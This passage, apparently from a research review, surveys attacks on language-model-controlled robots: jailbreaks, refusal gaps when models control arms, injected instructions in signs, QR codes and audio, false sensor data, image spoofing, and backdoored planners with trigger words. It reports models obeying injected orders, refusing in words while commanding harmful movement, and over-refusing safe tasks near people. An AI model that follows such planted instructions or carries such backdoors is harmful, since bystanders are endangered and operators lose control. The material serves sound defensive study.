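| Jailbreak wording that names the robot's own functions | 35 |
| Rewording by the older chatbot program | 17 |
| Rewording by RoboPAIR | 35 |

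The 100% figure is for an attacker who prepared in advance. RoboPAIR could reword the request for each task over ten rounds. For the Go2, it did this offline, on a copy of the assistant with hidden instructions that the experimenters had extracted from the robot. They then read the finished wordings to the Go2. A visitor who improvises may not need this preparation, because asking again without the incriminating details worked 34 times, almost as often as the automated search.

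That second request is also the clearest case of harmless text with a harmful use. On the Go2, delivering a bomb means walking a short distance and sitting down. Once the request no longer mentions the bomb, the only sign of the walk's purpose is the earlier exchange, which is still in the model's memory. The assistant's developers could hardly have trained it to refuse requests to walk and sit.

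The assistant's list of 24 functions included the switch for obstacle avoidance, a protection that runs beneath the model. A jailbreak could make the model turn it off, and the robot then walked into whatever stood in its path. If the integrator had left that function off the list, obstacle avoidance would have stayed on during the same jailbreak.

These models are now several generations old. A later audit by Huang and colleagues found that the Go2's assistant still refused requests inconsistently across languages.

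### Refusing in words while issuing the command

BadRobot, from the same year, showed that a model can refuse a harmful request in words while still commanding the robot to carry it out, a failure that has no counterpart in a chatbot. A model that controls a robot often produces a spoken reply for the user and a structured command for the robot's software at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 planner to attack a person with a knife, it apologized in the reply field but put the movement in the command field. The software reads only the command field, so the arm would begin to move despite the spoken refusal.

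Zhang and colleagues tested models in simulators and on real robot arms, using 277 harmful requests written for physical action. They argue that developers train refusals mostly on conversation, and that this training carries over poorly to code and other structured formats. They also got models to perform harmful actions by assigning them a villain's role, or by describing the physical steps without naming the harm.

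Later work supports the suspicion about formats but does not settle it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated medical robot, and the models complied with 54.4% of them on average. The paper suggests that having to answer in a command format weakens refusal, but it bases this on earlier research on text.

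Even if a harmful request gets past the model's refusal, the robot may not complete the movement. In a real-world test with a GPT-4o planner, *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) replaced 20 harmful instructions with sequences of innocent-looking actions. Eighteen got past the safety checks, and the robot completed 12.

### What has changed since 2024

Several of the RoboPAIR researchers, with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, published *Beyond alignment* in *Science Robotics* in April (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026). They argue that robots need layered protections that take account of context. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) illustrates their reasoning with hot water, which a robot may pour into a mug but not onto a hand. The researchers recommend explicit safety rules in the model's standing instructions,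 training data that covers safety, and checks at several stages of the system. One existing check is RoboGuard, which tests a plan against formal safety rules before the robot acts (*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, 2026).

The paper argues for a research programme, and the attacks that Penn Engineering cites from it come from earlier studies. In *AI robots can go rogue*, co-author Barez (2026) writes that the robots rejected openly malicious commands but obeyed when the request was framed as fiction. Barez gives no model versions or success rates, so readers cannot tell from the article whether newer models resist better.

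The best evidence on that point comes from robot arms. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same five hazardous tasks, both in text and as controllers of a two-armed robot. One openly violent task was to stab the object that wasn't bread, which was a baby doll. The other four, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved. The prompts contained little or no adversarial wording.

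The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled the simulated robot, depending on the interface. Six of the models then controlled the physical robot by setting the position of the gripper, and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three of those six also controlled the joint angles directly, and refused in 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, did not refuse any on the physical robot.

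Misidentifying objects explains part of this gap. It was the most common failure in the recordings, and both Sol models mistook the doll for some kind of bag. But the gap remained when Sun and colleagues gave the models a written list of the objects. In one test, they told the models that they controlled a robot and asked in text for a plan to put the can on the burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in water. The models refused 172 of 210 times. When they had the same list and actually controlled the simulated arms, they never refused any of the three requests.

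Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those it then tried to mix the two chemicals. In three trials, GPT-5.6 Sol identified a doll as a doll and then stabbed it. Stabbing a doll injures nobody, but the model had refused the same task every time it was given in text.

When the models refused, they nearly always did so before the robot moved, with only 12 of 214 refusals coming partway through a task. This suggests that the models check for harm only once, at the start. That would be a more serious weakness in a walking robot, because its surroundings keep changing after it sets off.

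These results do not prove that models have become worse since 2024. The Go2 and the Jackal refused over 90% of direct requests, but those requests named the harm. In four of the five tasks for the arms, the model had to discover the harm itself. On the doll task, the closest equivalent to the direct requests, the models refused in 70 of 118 physical trials.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested three GPT-6-generation models in control of a simulated arm. The requests included some with openly harmful aims, such as writing a prohibited slogan, and none of the models refused any request. GPT-6 Astra completed half of the malicious tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and all of them at its highest, though these rates are imprecise because there were only seven or eight such tasks per setting. Since the model never refused, the whole increase came from better execution,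 and only poor execution had prevented some of the harm at lower settings.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on a robot arm, and found rates of actual or potential harm from 9% to 77%, depending on the model. These rates combine failures to refuse with other errors, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. Some models also became too cautious on the physical robot when people were nearby, and failed to finish safe tasks that they had completed in simulation, so a high refusal rate may include many unnecessary refusals.

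Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the model it sells for robots, follows safety instructions and notices people better than ER 1.6 (Hansen and Xu). Google DeepMind rates ER 2 about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, on requests for harmful content. Neither result measures how well ER 2 resists a user who keeps rewording a request.

Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) tested how stable ER 2's refusals are in *Refusals That Bend*. They gave ER 2 written safety rules, of the kind that *Beyond alignment* recommends, and showed it pictures of places along with 1,121 unsafe instructions. It refused 846 of them, or 75%. They then used an image editor to add everyday objects to each picture, one at a time, without making the task any safer. For 20.2% of the refused tasks, ER 2 complied after at least one of the objects was added.

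Adding one object to the picture reversed a refusal 5.68% of the time on average, compared with 0.24% when the experimenters repeated the question with the original picture. Objects from a fixed list worked about as well as ones chosen for the task. Refusals were most fragile when the hazard came from combining an instruction and a scene that were not alarming on their own. In this test, ER 2 only wrote plans and did not move a robot. Still, its answer could change without an attacker, for example because somebody left a mug on a table.

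Newer models refuse readily in conversation, but the tests show no reliable improvement when a model controls a robot. For legged robots, the 2024 Go2 trials still provide the clearest success rates. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for a current model on a robot dog or a humanoid.

### Could the user simply steer the robot by hand?

These attacks matter less than they seem to when an owner is alone with a Go2, because an owner who wants to hurt someone with the robot can use the controller. All seven harmful tasks in the RoboPAIR tests used the robot's ordinary functions. An owner can drive the robot into a person or park it in front of an emergency exit faster with the controller than by persuading a voice assistant to do it. Robey and colleagues also count the need for physical access as a considerable barrier to their attacks on the Go2 and the Jackal.

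A model's refusals cannot restrain an owner who can install a different model, as is possible on a platform like OM1. Robey and colleagues note that owners have mounted guns or flamethrowers on the Go2, a robot dog. When a robot is armed this way, the weapon is a much greater danger than the wording of a request.

A jailbreak gives an attacker new abilities when the person talking to the robot is not the person who controls it. A robot in a hospital corridor or hotel lobby may take spoken requests from anyone, while its handheld controller is locked in an office. A visitor cannot steer the robot by hand, but a successful jailbreak lets them control its movement and camera. The robot's login does not prevent this, because it checks which program is sending commands, not who is speaking.

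Remote users gain even more, because the robot can show them a room they could not otherwise see. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), a test of models in charge of a mobile robot, the experimenters asked over chat for a picture of a laptop with a confidential document on its screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent it, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 did not send a picture but described where the laptop was.

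Unlike a handheld controller, the model can also give an attacker access to more than the robot's movement functions. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report gaining root access (full control of the operating system) through the AI agent on a Unitree robot.

There is less evidence on whether a model gives malicious users skills they lack. When asked to find weapons, the jailbroken Jackal also suggested ways to hurt people with desks and chairs, but this takes little expertise. Project Fetch provides better evidence, because the model's programming help saved beginners hours of work. A beginner could use the same help to make a robot follow a particular person around a building, which is tedious by hand and requires constant attention. But the task in Project Fetch was harmless, and no experiment has compared what malicious beginners achieve on a robot with and without a model.

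The objection also leaves out users who mean no harm. Someone who asks a robot to put a spray can on the stove may not have read the label, and would not have steered the arm there if they had known what was in the can. A model that recognised the hazard would protect this user, but in the tests by Sun and colleagues, none of the 174 runs that complied with the burner request mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.

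## Instructions hidden in what the robot sees and hears

A prompt injection comes from a third party, unlike a jailbreak, which comes from the person who gives the robot its orders, so the owner's own request can be harmless. The attacker leaves an instruction where the robot will pick it up, such as on a sheet of paper, in a QR code or in a remark near the microphone. They don't have to log in or talk to the robot as a user, and they may have left the building before the robot sees a written instruction.

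### Why a model can obey a sign

Conventional perception software gives only the kinds of answer its developers planned. An object detector picks from a fixed list of categories, such as "person" or "chair", and marks each object's location in the image. Spot's obstacle grid records walls and raised surfaces. Neither interprets the words on a poster saying that the corridor is clear. A car with conventional software may brake for a stop sign, but only because a programmer made it brake when it detects one. Altered images without any text can still make such software report the wrong object or distance, but they can't give it a new task.

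A multimodal model has no such fixed list. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe how it works with a short formula:

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\ f_t(p)\big)$$

Here *I* is the camera image and *p* is the text prompt, which includes the robot's standing instructions and the owner's request. The image encoder *f_v* and the text encoder *f_t* turn the image and prompt into lists of numbers of the same kind. The language model *f_l* processes them together and produces the output *y*, which on a robot is the next command.

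The words on a sign therefore enter the same calculation as the owner's words, and nothing in the formula marks which of them the robot should obey, so the model has to infer that from context. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers can probably never rule out prompt injection completely, because language models can't reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. Sound raises the same problem if a speech-recognition program transcribes everything the microphone picks up, because the model then receives a bystander's words along with the owner's.

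Integrators can't simply stop the model from reading text, because reading is one of the reasons to use it. A delivery robot needs to read room numbers and should notice a "wet floor" sign. Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers who direct traffic with handheld signs, which self-driving cars have struggled to follow.

In their test on a small wheeled vehicle, a printed sign led GPT-4o to choose the wrong driving command. They parked a second vehicle directly in front of the first, so the correct command was to stop, and attached a sign telling the reader to go ahead. GPT-4o had to choose a command based on a picture from the first vehicle's camera. It described the obstacle, quoted the sign, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and chose to proceed.

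A better camera would not have helped, because GPT-4o had already seen the obstacle. The software below the model would have had no basis for rejecting "proceed", which is a valid command. On a Go2, an integrator's program would convert that output into a forward speed, and the locomotion policy, which receives no images, would convert the speed into steps. Obstacle avoidance could still stop the robot before it reached the obstacle, if it was switched on.

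### The BT6 tests on a Go2

The security team BT6 presented the most direct demonstration of such an attack on a legged robot at the Black Hat USA 2026 conference in August. Antipov (2026) describes the tests in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, an article on a Russian security news site. BT6 attacked a Unitree Go2 with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 only through the robot's standard camera and microphone, without breaking into the controller, stealing a password or changing the firmware. The team calls the method "kinetic prompt injection".

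In the spoken test, someone said phrases near the robot, and the microphone passed them to the model along with all the other sound it picked up. The system could then switch to more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech. The team also tried this through the camera, with material in view that became part of the model's task.

Another demonstration used a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code. A QR code has an advantage over a written sign for an attacker because people nearby can't read it. Antipov does not explain whether Gemini decoded the QR code itself or received the text from a separate program. If a separate program decoded it, an integrator could block this attack by removing that program, without affecting the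 model's ability to read ordinary signs.

BT6 sorts the failures into three classes:

- An outsider's instruction makes the robot move in a way that conflicts with its task or its safety rules.
- Material supplied by the attacker takes the operator's place as the source of commands.
- The robot ignores, delays or reinterprets later commands because of something it took in earlier.

The last of these is especially dangerous for anyone trying to stop the robot. A spoken "stop" that goes through the model is just more text in its input, and the attacker's earlier text may override it. Taking down the sign may not help either if the instruction is still in the model's memory. An emergency stop that bypasses the model works in all three cases, which is another reason to give a person one.

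BT6 also examined the Go2's firmware and found a built-in skill called attack_people() and a separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance. The team concluded that a combination of assigned roles could disable object detection and so bypass some of the robot's protections. It also described a way to forge sensor data.

The skill's name is alarming, but Antipov does not say what movement it produces or whether Gemini could call it during the tests. Whether Gemini could call it depends on which functions BT6 had connected to the model. A model can't call a skill in the firmware if the integrator leaves it off the list of connected functions and doesn't let the model run its own code. More is known about the switch for obstacle avoidance, because a jailbroken model could turn obstacle avoidance off in the RoboPAIR tests. An injected instruction could make a model do the same.

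Antipov gives no success rates or numbers of trials, and reports no reply from Google or Unitree. According to the article's headline, the robot dog attacked a person, but the text describes only aggressive behaviour and a change in behaviour caused by the QR code. The demonstration shows that injection can affect a real robot dog run by a current model, but not how often, or whether ER 2.0 resists it better than ER 1.6. Google states that the newer model follows safety instructions more closely.

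BT6 points out that police and military organisations already use or test such robots, and that the robots can carry extra equipment. An injected order to run at someone would be far more serious if the robot were carrying a weapon or a heavy load.

### How often printed signs work

The best sources for success rates are experiments with other kinds of robots. Besides the small vehicle, Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks on images. In the first, a simulated drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing, and the attacker's sign was on the unsafe one. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM answered questions about recorded street scenes and then chose an action. In the third, a drone program called CloudTrack searched simulated images for a particular police car, and the attacker had labelled an ordinary car as a police vehicle.

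The models were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. The table shows how often each model chose what the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the experimenters tested the models on images they had not used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
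| Driving system in street scenes | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside its path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the street scenes, InternVL made the attacker's choice a third of the time even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was much more reliable than InternVL without a sign, but much easier to redirect with one. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, models that read better may also be easier to hijack with a sign, unless developers train them to treat text they see as untrusted.

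The vehicle figures come from photographs taken with the robot's camera in varying light and positions, and their margins of error reach 18 points. The team also ran the landing task as a continuous simulated flight. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the other roof in 92% of runs when a sign there declared it safe, even though the drone's height and viewing angle and the lighting kept changing.

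These results are for carefully prepared signs. A program queried the models to find effective wording and colours, and the attacker was assumed to know the robot's task and standing instructions. Improvised signs did worse. Two plain signs failed to get DriveLM to drive past pedestrians on a crossing, but one worked after its colour was changed. In the landing task, well-chosen words redirected GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases in plain black and white, and in 72.8% with tuned colours. Poorly chosen words succeeded in 6.3%, whatever the colours. In UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), co-author Cardenas says the team does not yet understand why appearance can make the difference.

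The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, so a bystander might see a sign without understanding it.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, tested attacks that used plain printed sheets. The researchers photographed a robot arm's workspace from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note on the table. The models had to select which item the arm should pick up and which basket it should go in. Fruit belonged in the blue basket. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer matched the note's instructions. The arm did not carry out any of the plans.

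The experimenters tested 20 hostile notes and one harmless one with three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the operator's command and three models. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials, of which 5,400 were attacks. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of attacks on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never led to the kind of wrong basket the attackers wanted.

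The number of trials makes these rates look more precise than they are, because the ten repetitions of each situation used the same picture and question, with the models set to give the most repeatable answers possible. Each model faced only 180 different attack situations, and the rates depend heavily on which notes the experimenters chose to write.

The differences between kinds of note are more informative than the totals:

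| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General label, such as a sign marking a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| Order that claims to come from the system, the operator or a safety procedure | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |

Each range covers the three wordings of the operator's command. New sorting rules worked only when the operator had spelled out the full rule for fruit, vegetables and everything else, and never when the command just named the blue basket. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to replace. For both GPT-4o and Gemini, the most detailed command had the highest overall attack rate, so an owner can't count on more detailed instructions to protect the robot.

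General labels failed against the arm, but a false label on a car deceived CloudTrack most of the time in the drone tests. The tasks were different. CloudTrack had to identify an object, and the writing on a car is normally good evidence of what it is. The arm's command already specified the destination, so the model didn't need a label on the table to choose one. A robot dog told to find room 12 has a task more like the drone's. An attacker could send it to the wrong room by swapping the number plates, without writing anything that looks like an instruction.

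In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly yielded to it. That conclusion may be too strong, because the answer format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so it could be a later justification. But the explanations make it unlikely that the models overlooked or misread the notes.

Qwen's low rate also offers limited reassurance, because its responses usually did not mention the note when the attack failed. Qwen may overlook text in the scene, in which case larger or more colourful notes could work better.

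The simplest defence in the study was a standing instruction to ignore any text in the scene. It cut the attack success rate to 0.3% on Gemini and to zero on Qwen, but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Asking the model to check its own plan in a separate call left the rate at 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. Covering all text in the picture before the model received it stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading a medicine label or a room number.

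All the models in these two studies are at least a generation old; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. Detailed attack success rates exist for older models on wheeled robots, robot arms and simulated drones. BT6 demonstrated an attack on a legged robot running a newer model, which Google opened to developers only in July, but did not measure how often the attack succeeds.

### When other software converts the sensor data

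In many robots, separate programs convert images and sound to text, and the model receives only the text. In OM1, for example, the language model receives labels for what the camera sees. Hidden instructions can still reach the model, according to *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026), a June study of robots built on ROS 2. ROS 2 is a widely used open-source framework that passes messages between a robot's programs.

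Dorzhiev simulated a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. A text-recognition program read labels on objects and sent the words to a language model, which chose one of two zones for the robot to drive to. Each attack label named the correct zone and then directed the robot to the other one. One openly told the model to disregard its instructions, another imitated a system message on a new line, and the third imitated the markers that separate parts of a prompt. Dorzhiev tested each label 100 times on each of five models.

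| Model | Open override | Imitated system message | Imitated prompt markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The largest Llama model obeyed every label, while the smaller one resisted the open override every time, so size alone does not protect a model. Dorzhiev's untested explanation is that Llama 3 8B and Qwen may have learned to reject familiar phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, but not other forms of the same attack.

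The 61% for DeepSeek shows why the number of runs matters, because the same label had seemed to work every time in a trial of only five runs. Dorzhiev counted 15 of the 100 later runs as failed attacks because the model's service answered too late, so some of DeepSeek's apparent resistance was due to a slow connection.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a robot that gets its owner's orders separately from the text it sees. Dorzhiev's robot also took its ordinary orders from labels, so the attack competed with another phrase on the same label rather than with an operator's command. Far fewer notes succeeded in the Singapore study, where the operator's command came separately.

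For the audio test, a synthetic voice spoke the same three attacks, and a speech-recognition program transcribed them. DeepSeek followed the open override and the imitated system message in all 30 runs each, and the imitated prompt markers in 29, with the other run timing out. The transcription of the prompt-marker attack had a word error rate of 92%, but the name of the target zone survived, which was enough for the attack to work. Poor speech recognition is therefore a weak defence. All 30 runs of each attack used the same transcription of one clean recording, so they provide little evidence of how well the attacks would work in a noisy room.

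The third test fed the model false lidar data. A program summarised the distances around the robot in words, such as whether an obstacle was close in front, and placed the summary in the model's standing instructions. False readings made DeepSeek turn or stop in all 90 runs. In one variant, the readings showed obstacles in seven directions but none ahead, and the robot still stopped.

Feeding the robot false sensor data requires access to the messages inside its software, so an attacker can't do it with a sign. Someone with that access could usually send speed commands directly, as Dorzhiev acknowledges, but false sensor data is mainly harder to notice. The robot's log would show a sensible reaction to an obstacle, and a monitor that accepts any movement the model has ordered would not flag it. Stopping for a reported obstacle is correct behaviour, so the test shows that nothing checks whether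 the readings are plausible.

Dorzhiev added a filter that looked for suspicious phrases and sent doubtful cases to a second model. It blocked all the attacks it had rules for and let 20 harmless commands through. Disguised attacks got past it in 58 of 570 trials, and two of the 19 disguises accounted for all 58.

### False warnings that make the robot stop

Attackers can also exploit a model's caution. A robot should halt when someone shouts a warning, but it may also halt for a recording played by a hidden loudspeaker. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested how easily short false warnings could stop a simulated home robot. Its standing instructions resembled those of the Go2's voice assistant, and it could choose among 25 functions. They supplied computer-generated pictures of rooms and typed the warnings into the audio transcript, so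 they used no loudspeaker or physical robot.

Some of the 15 phrases tested were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and others were reports of a danger such as smoke or an overheating motor. With the five most effective phrases and no defence, Gemini 3 Flash stopped in 71% of trials, GPT-5 Nano in 70%, InternVL3.5 in 45% and Qwen3-VL in 84%.

Orders to stop worked better than reports of danger. The most effective report was of an overheating motor, and Steinberg and Gal think this is because the camera couldn't disprove it. A warning about a spill on the floor, which should show up in the picture, stopped the robot far less often.

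Two different warnings worked better than the same one twice. Two different warnings stopped Qwen in 90% of trials, compared with 46% for a repeated warning. Three different warnings stopped Gemini in 98% of trials. The models' explanations often cited the warnings as separate pieces of evidence that confirmed each other. Safety engineers also give more weight to a danger when independent sensors agree on it, but when a model receives only a transcript, nothing in its input shows that both warnings came from one loudspeaker.

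The obvious remedy is to tell the model to be more sceptical. Steinberg and Gal compared seven sets of standing instructions, including the undefended version. They counted how often the robot stopped completely and, separately, how often there was any disruption, which also includes alerting a person or using a turn to acknowledge the message. The table shows averages across the four models for the five strongest phrases.

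| What the standing instructions say about audio | Robot stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on the registered operator's voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check warnings against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Carry on cautiously and alert the operator | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 9% | 41% |

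The rule about the operator's voice had little effect because the model received only text and could not compare voices. The rule requiring three warnings produced the fewest stops, but an attacker who knew about it could play three warnings.

When told to ignore all audio, every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A false alarm and a real one can use identical words, so an instruction that makes the model disregard one will usually make it disregard the other. None of the tested instructions kept the robot both available and responsive to real hazards.

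The disruption figures need some caution because they don't distinguish between a robot that freezes and one that says it has heard the message and will carry on. Qwen often did the latter even without an attack. When told to ignore audio, it showed some disruption in 98% of attacks, but the attack accounted for only 31.5 percentage points of that.

Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen with its safety training removed. It stopped about as often as the original, 14.5% of the time compared with 13.8% across all conditions. The weakness seems to come from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, so weakening its safety training would not fix it.

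For most robot dogs, an unnecessary stop is a nuisance that delays work, since the balance controller keeps the robot standing. A stop is more serious if the robot is blocking a fire exit or carrying something urgent. Steinberg and Gal concede that an attacker in the building could disrupt the robot more simply, by standing in its way. They are more concerned about a compromised online speech-recognition service, which could send false warnings to many robots at once, though they did not test this.

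They recommend handling the problem outside the model, for example by verifying the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches it or by detecting warnings with a separate program. Speed is another reason, since a robot can walk several metres before a slow model responds to a shouted "stop". A small speech detector connected directly to the movement software could react much sooner, and the integrator could then tell the model to ignore strangers. The detector would still respond to an attacker's recording, and an owner who wants any bystander to be able to stop the robot has to accept that some will do it for no good reason.

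## Altered images, backdoored models and weaknesses of learned walking

Even if strangers' instructions never reach the model, a robot is still vulnerable to false camera images, tampering with the model before delivery, and weaknesses in its walking software.

### Refusals that depend on a true image

A model can refuse to stab a doll only if it recognises the doll. In November 2026, Robocurve published an experiment on this called RoboSpoof. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes the company as a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI models and robots do real-world tasks. According to ASCII.jp (2026), five multimodal models controlled two robot arms using camera images, and the experimenters gave them five dangerous tasks. One was to stab the object on the table, which was a doll. The models received the true image, a blurred one, or one altered to make the object look harmless.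 In the doll task, the altered image showed an apple in the doll's place.

| Image given to the models | Dangerous attempts in 300 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 | 97% |

With the apple in the image, the models had no reason to refuse, since putting a knife into an apple is normal kitchen work. More refusal training would do little to stop the models from complying, because the request is harmless in the scene they receive.

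Blurring the images, which hid the object without putting anything harmless in its place, alone accounted for 182 of the 210 additional attempts. The models mostly went ahead without a clear view of what they were handling. Developers could train a model to move the camera closer or ask the user, though this would interrupt ordinary work more often. Blur can also occur without an attacker. A dirty lens or poor light might be enough, and the camera on a robot dog shakes as it walks. ASCII.jp does not report how strong the blur was, so it is unclear how blurred an everyday image would have to be to have the same effect.

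A clear image doesn't guarantee a refusal either. Sun, Leet and colleagues also used unaltered images and a similar doll task, but the models they tested refused far less often, perhaps because the requests were worded differently or the models were different. Sun and Zhang gave GPT-6 Astra five harmful tasks on a real arm, one trial each, with views from two cameras, and it completed all five. In two tasks, a bare computer memory module was clearly visible before the arm moved. The model rubbed the module with a wet tissue in one task and poured water over it in the other, without inspecting it or warning the user.

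RoboSpoof altered the images on their way from the camera to the model. An attacker would need access to the video stream to do the same. As with false lidar data, the main advantage over sending movement commands directly is that the attack is harder to notice.

The percentages apply to arms handling objects, but the same kinds of model can steer a robot dog, and their refusals there also depend on recognising what is in the image. For example, a model has to tell a cardboard box from a child to judge whether walking into it is acceptable. If the robot has obstacle avoidance that uses separate depth cameras or lidar, an altered colour image won't affect that system, and the robot may still stop in time. Obstacle avoidance would not help when the harm is following or filming someone.

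An attacker without access to the video stream can rearrange the scene. *EnvTrap* (2026) tested this on VLA models and other learned robot controllers with 143 scene templates, each with matching safe and hazardous versions. A change in the layout made the usual movement dangerous, but the controllers tended to carry on anyway. Adding a safety module trained to consider consequences cut the traps' success rate by an average of 76.3 percentage points in simulation and 62.9 points on physical robots, so the traps must have worked at least that often on average without it. A walking robot meets similar changes without any attacker, for instance when somebody leaves a box at the top of a staircase.

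Much smaller changes can make a model fail at harmless tasks. In the University of Maryland study *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues slightly varied the instructions or images given to two systems that handle objects. This reduced the success rates by 22.2% in one system and 14.6% in the other. These figures count unfinished tasks, most of which would be a nuisance rather than a danger. They can't be used to predict how often a robot dog would take a wrong turn, but a walking robot gets a slightly different image at every step, so the same sensitivity would matter at least as much.

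### Backdoors in the planning model

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen signal triggers hidden behaviour. The attacker plants the backdoor while the model is being trained or adapted, and afterwards needs only to produce the signal.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026) planted backdoors in language models that plan a robot's tasks. It assumed a common arrangement in which many robots send requests to a general-purpose model on another company's server. To adapt the model to a kitchen, for example, the robot's maker leaves the model unchanged and trains a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that accompanies each request and steers the model's answer. The attacker supplies the training data for the soft prompt or has access to the training itself, but can't change the robot or the model on the server.

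In simplified form, the training minimises the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x),\, y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(F(x + t),\, y_t\big)$$

Here *F* is the model with its soft prompt, *x* is an ordinary request and *y* is the correct plan for it. When the trigger word *t* is added to the request, the model should produce the attacker's plan *y_t*. The first term keeps the robot useful, which is also why ordinary testing doesn't expose the backdoor.

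Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The models produced every step of the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time when the request contained a trigger word, and behaved safely in 99.4% to 100% of cases when it did not. The researchers also had five of the models plan six chores in a simulated household, using requests without a trigger. All five had a slightly higher average success rate after the tampering. Success rates rose by more than 30 percentage points on some chores and fell by more than 30 percentage points on others, so a maker who noticed a drop on one chore would have little reason to suspect an attack.

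A model can have many such triggers. With 20 triggers, even the least reliable one worked 98.1% of the time, and other words set off the harmful plan in 1.6% of cases. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that using many triggers makes the backdoor harder to find, because existing detection methods mostly look for one strong link between a trigger and a result.

All these rates are for written plans. In a physical demonstration, the team used a tampered planner to control a robot arm on a wheeled Segway base. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand. Popular Science also describes PROTEA, the team's program for checking such plans.

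The attack did not depend on the robot's wheels. A robot dog that turns a language model's plan into named skills would carry out a planted plan in the same way, provided that its skills allow something harmful. An attacker could do less harm with a dog that can only walk, sit and take pictures than with an arm near a knife. The team did not test the large commercial models now offered for robots, so the result is weak evidence of how those models would behave.

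Robot makers are exposed to backdoors because they often can't inspect the models they buy. A company that rents a model from another firm doesn't see its training data, and reading the model's weights doesn't reveal a backdoor. Acceptance tests consist mostly of ordinary requests, which a backdoored model handles well. A backdoor can get in even when the model supplier is trustworthy. In the MuTRAP experiments, the model on the server was clean, and the backdoor came from the adaptation, which a maker might leave to a contractor or base on a purchased dataset. If a company used one backdoored adaptation for a whole fleet, every robot would have the same backdoor.

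### A trigger under the robot's feet

In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) tested a backdoor designed for a legged robot. Its trigger is a patch of small stones or low spikes on the floor. When the robot walks over the patch, its feet register an unusual pattern of contact, and the backdoored planner starts choosing destinations near a person.

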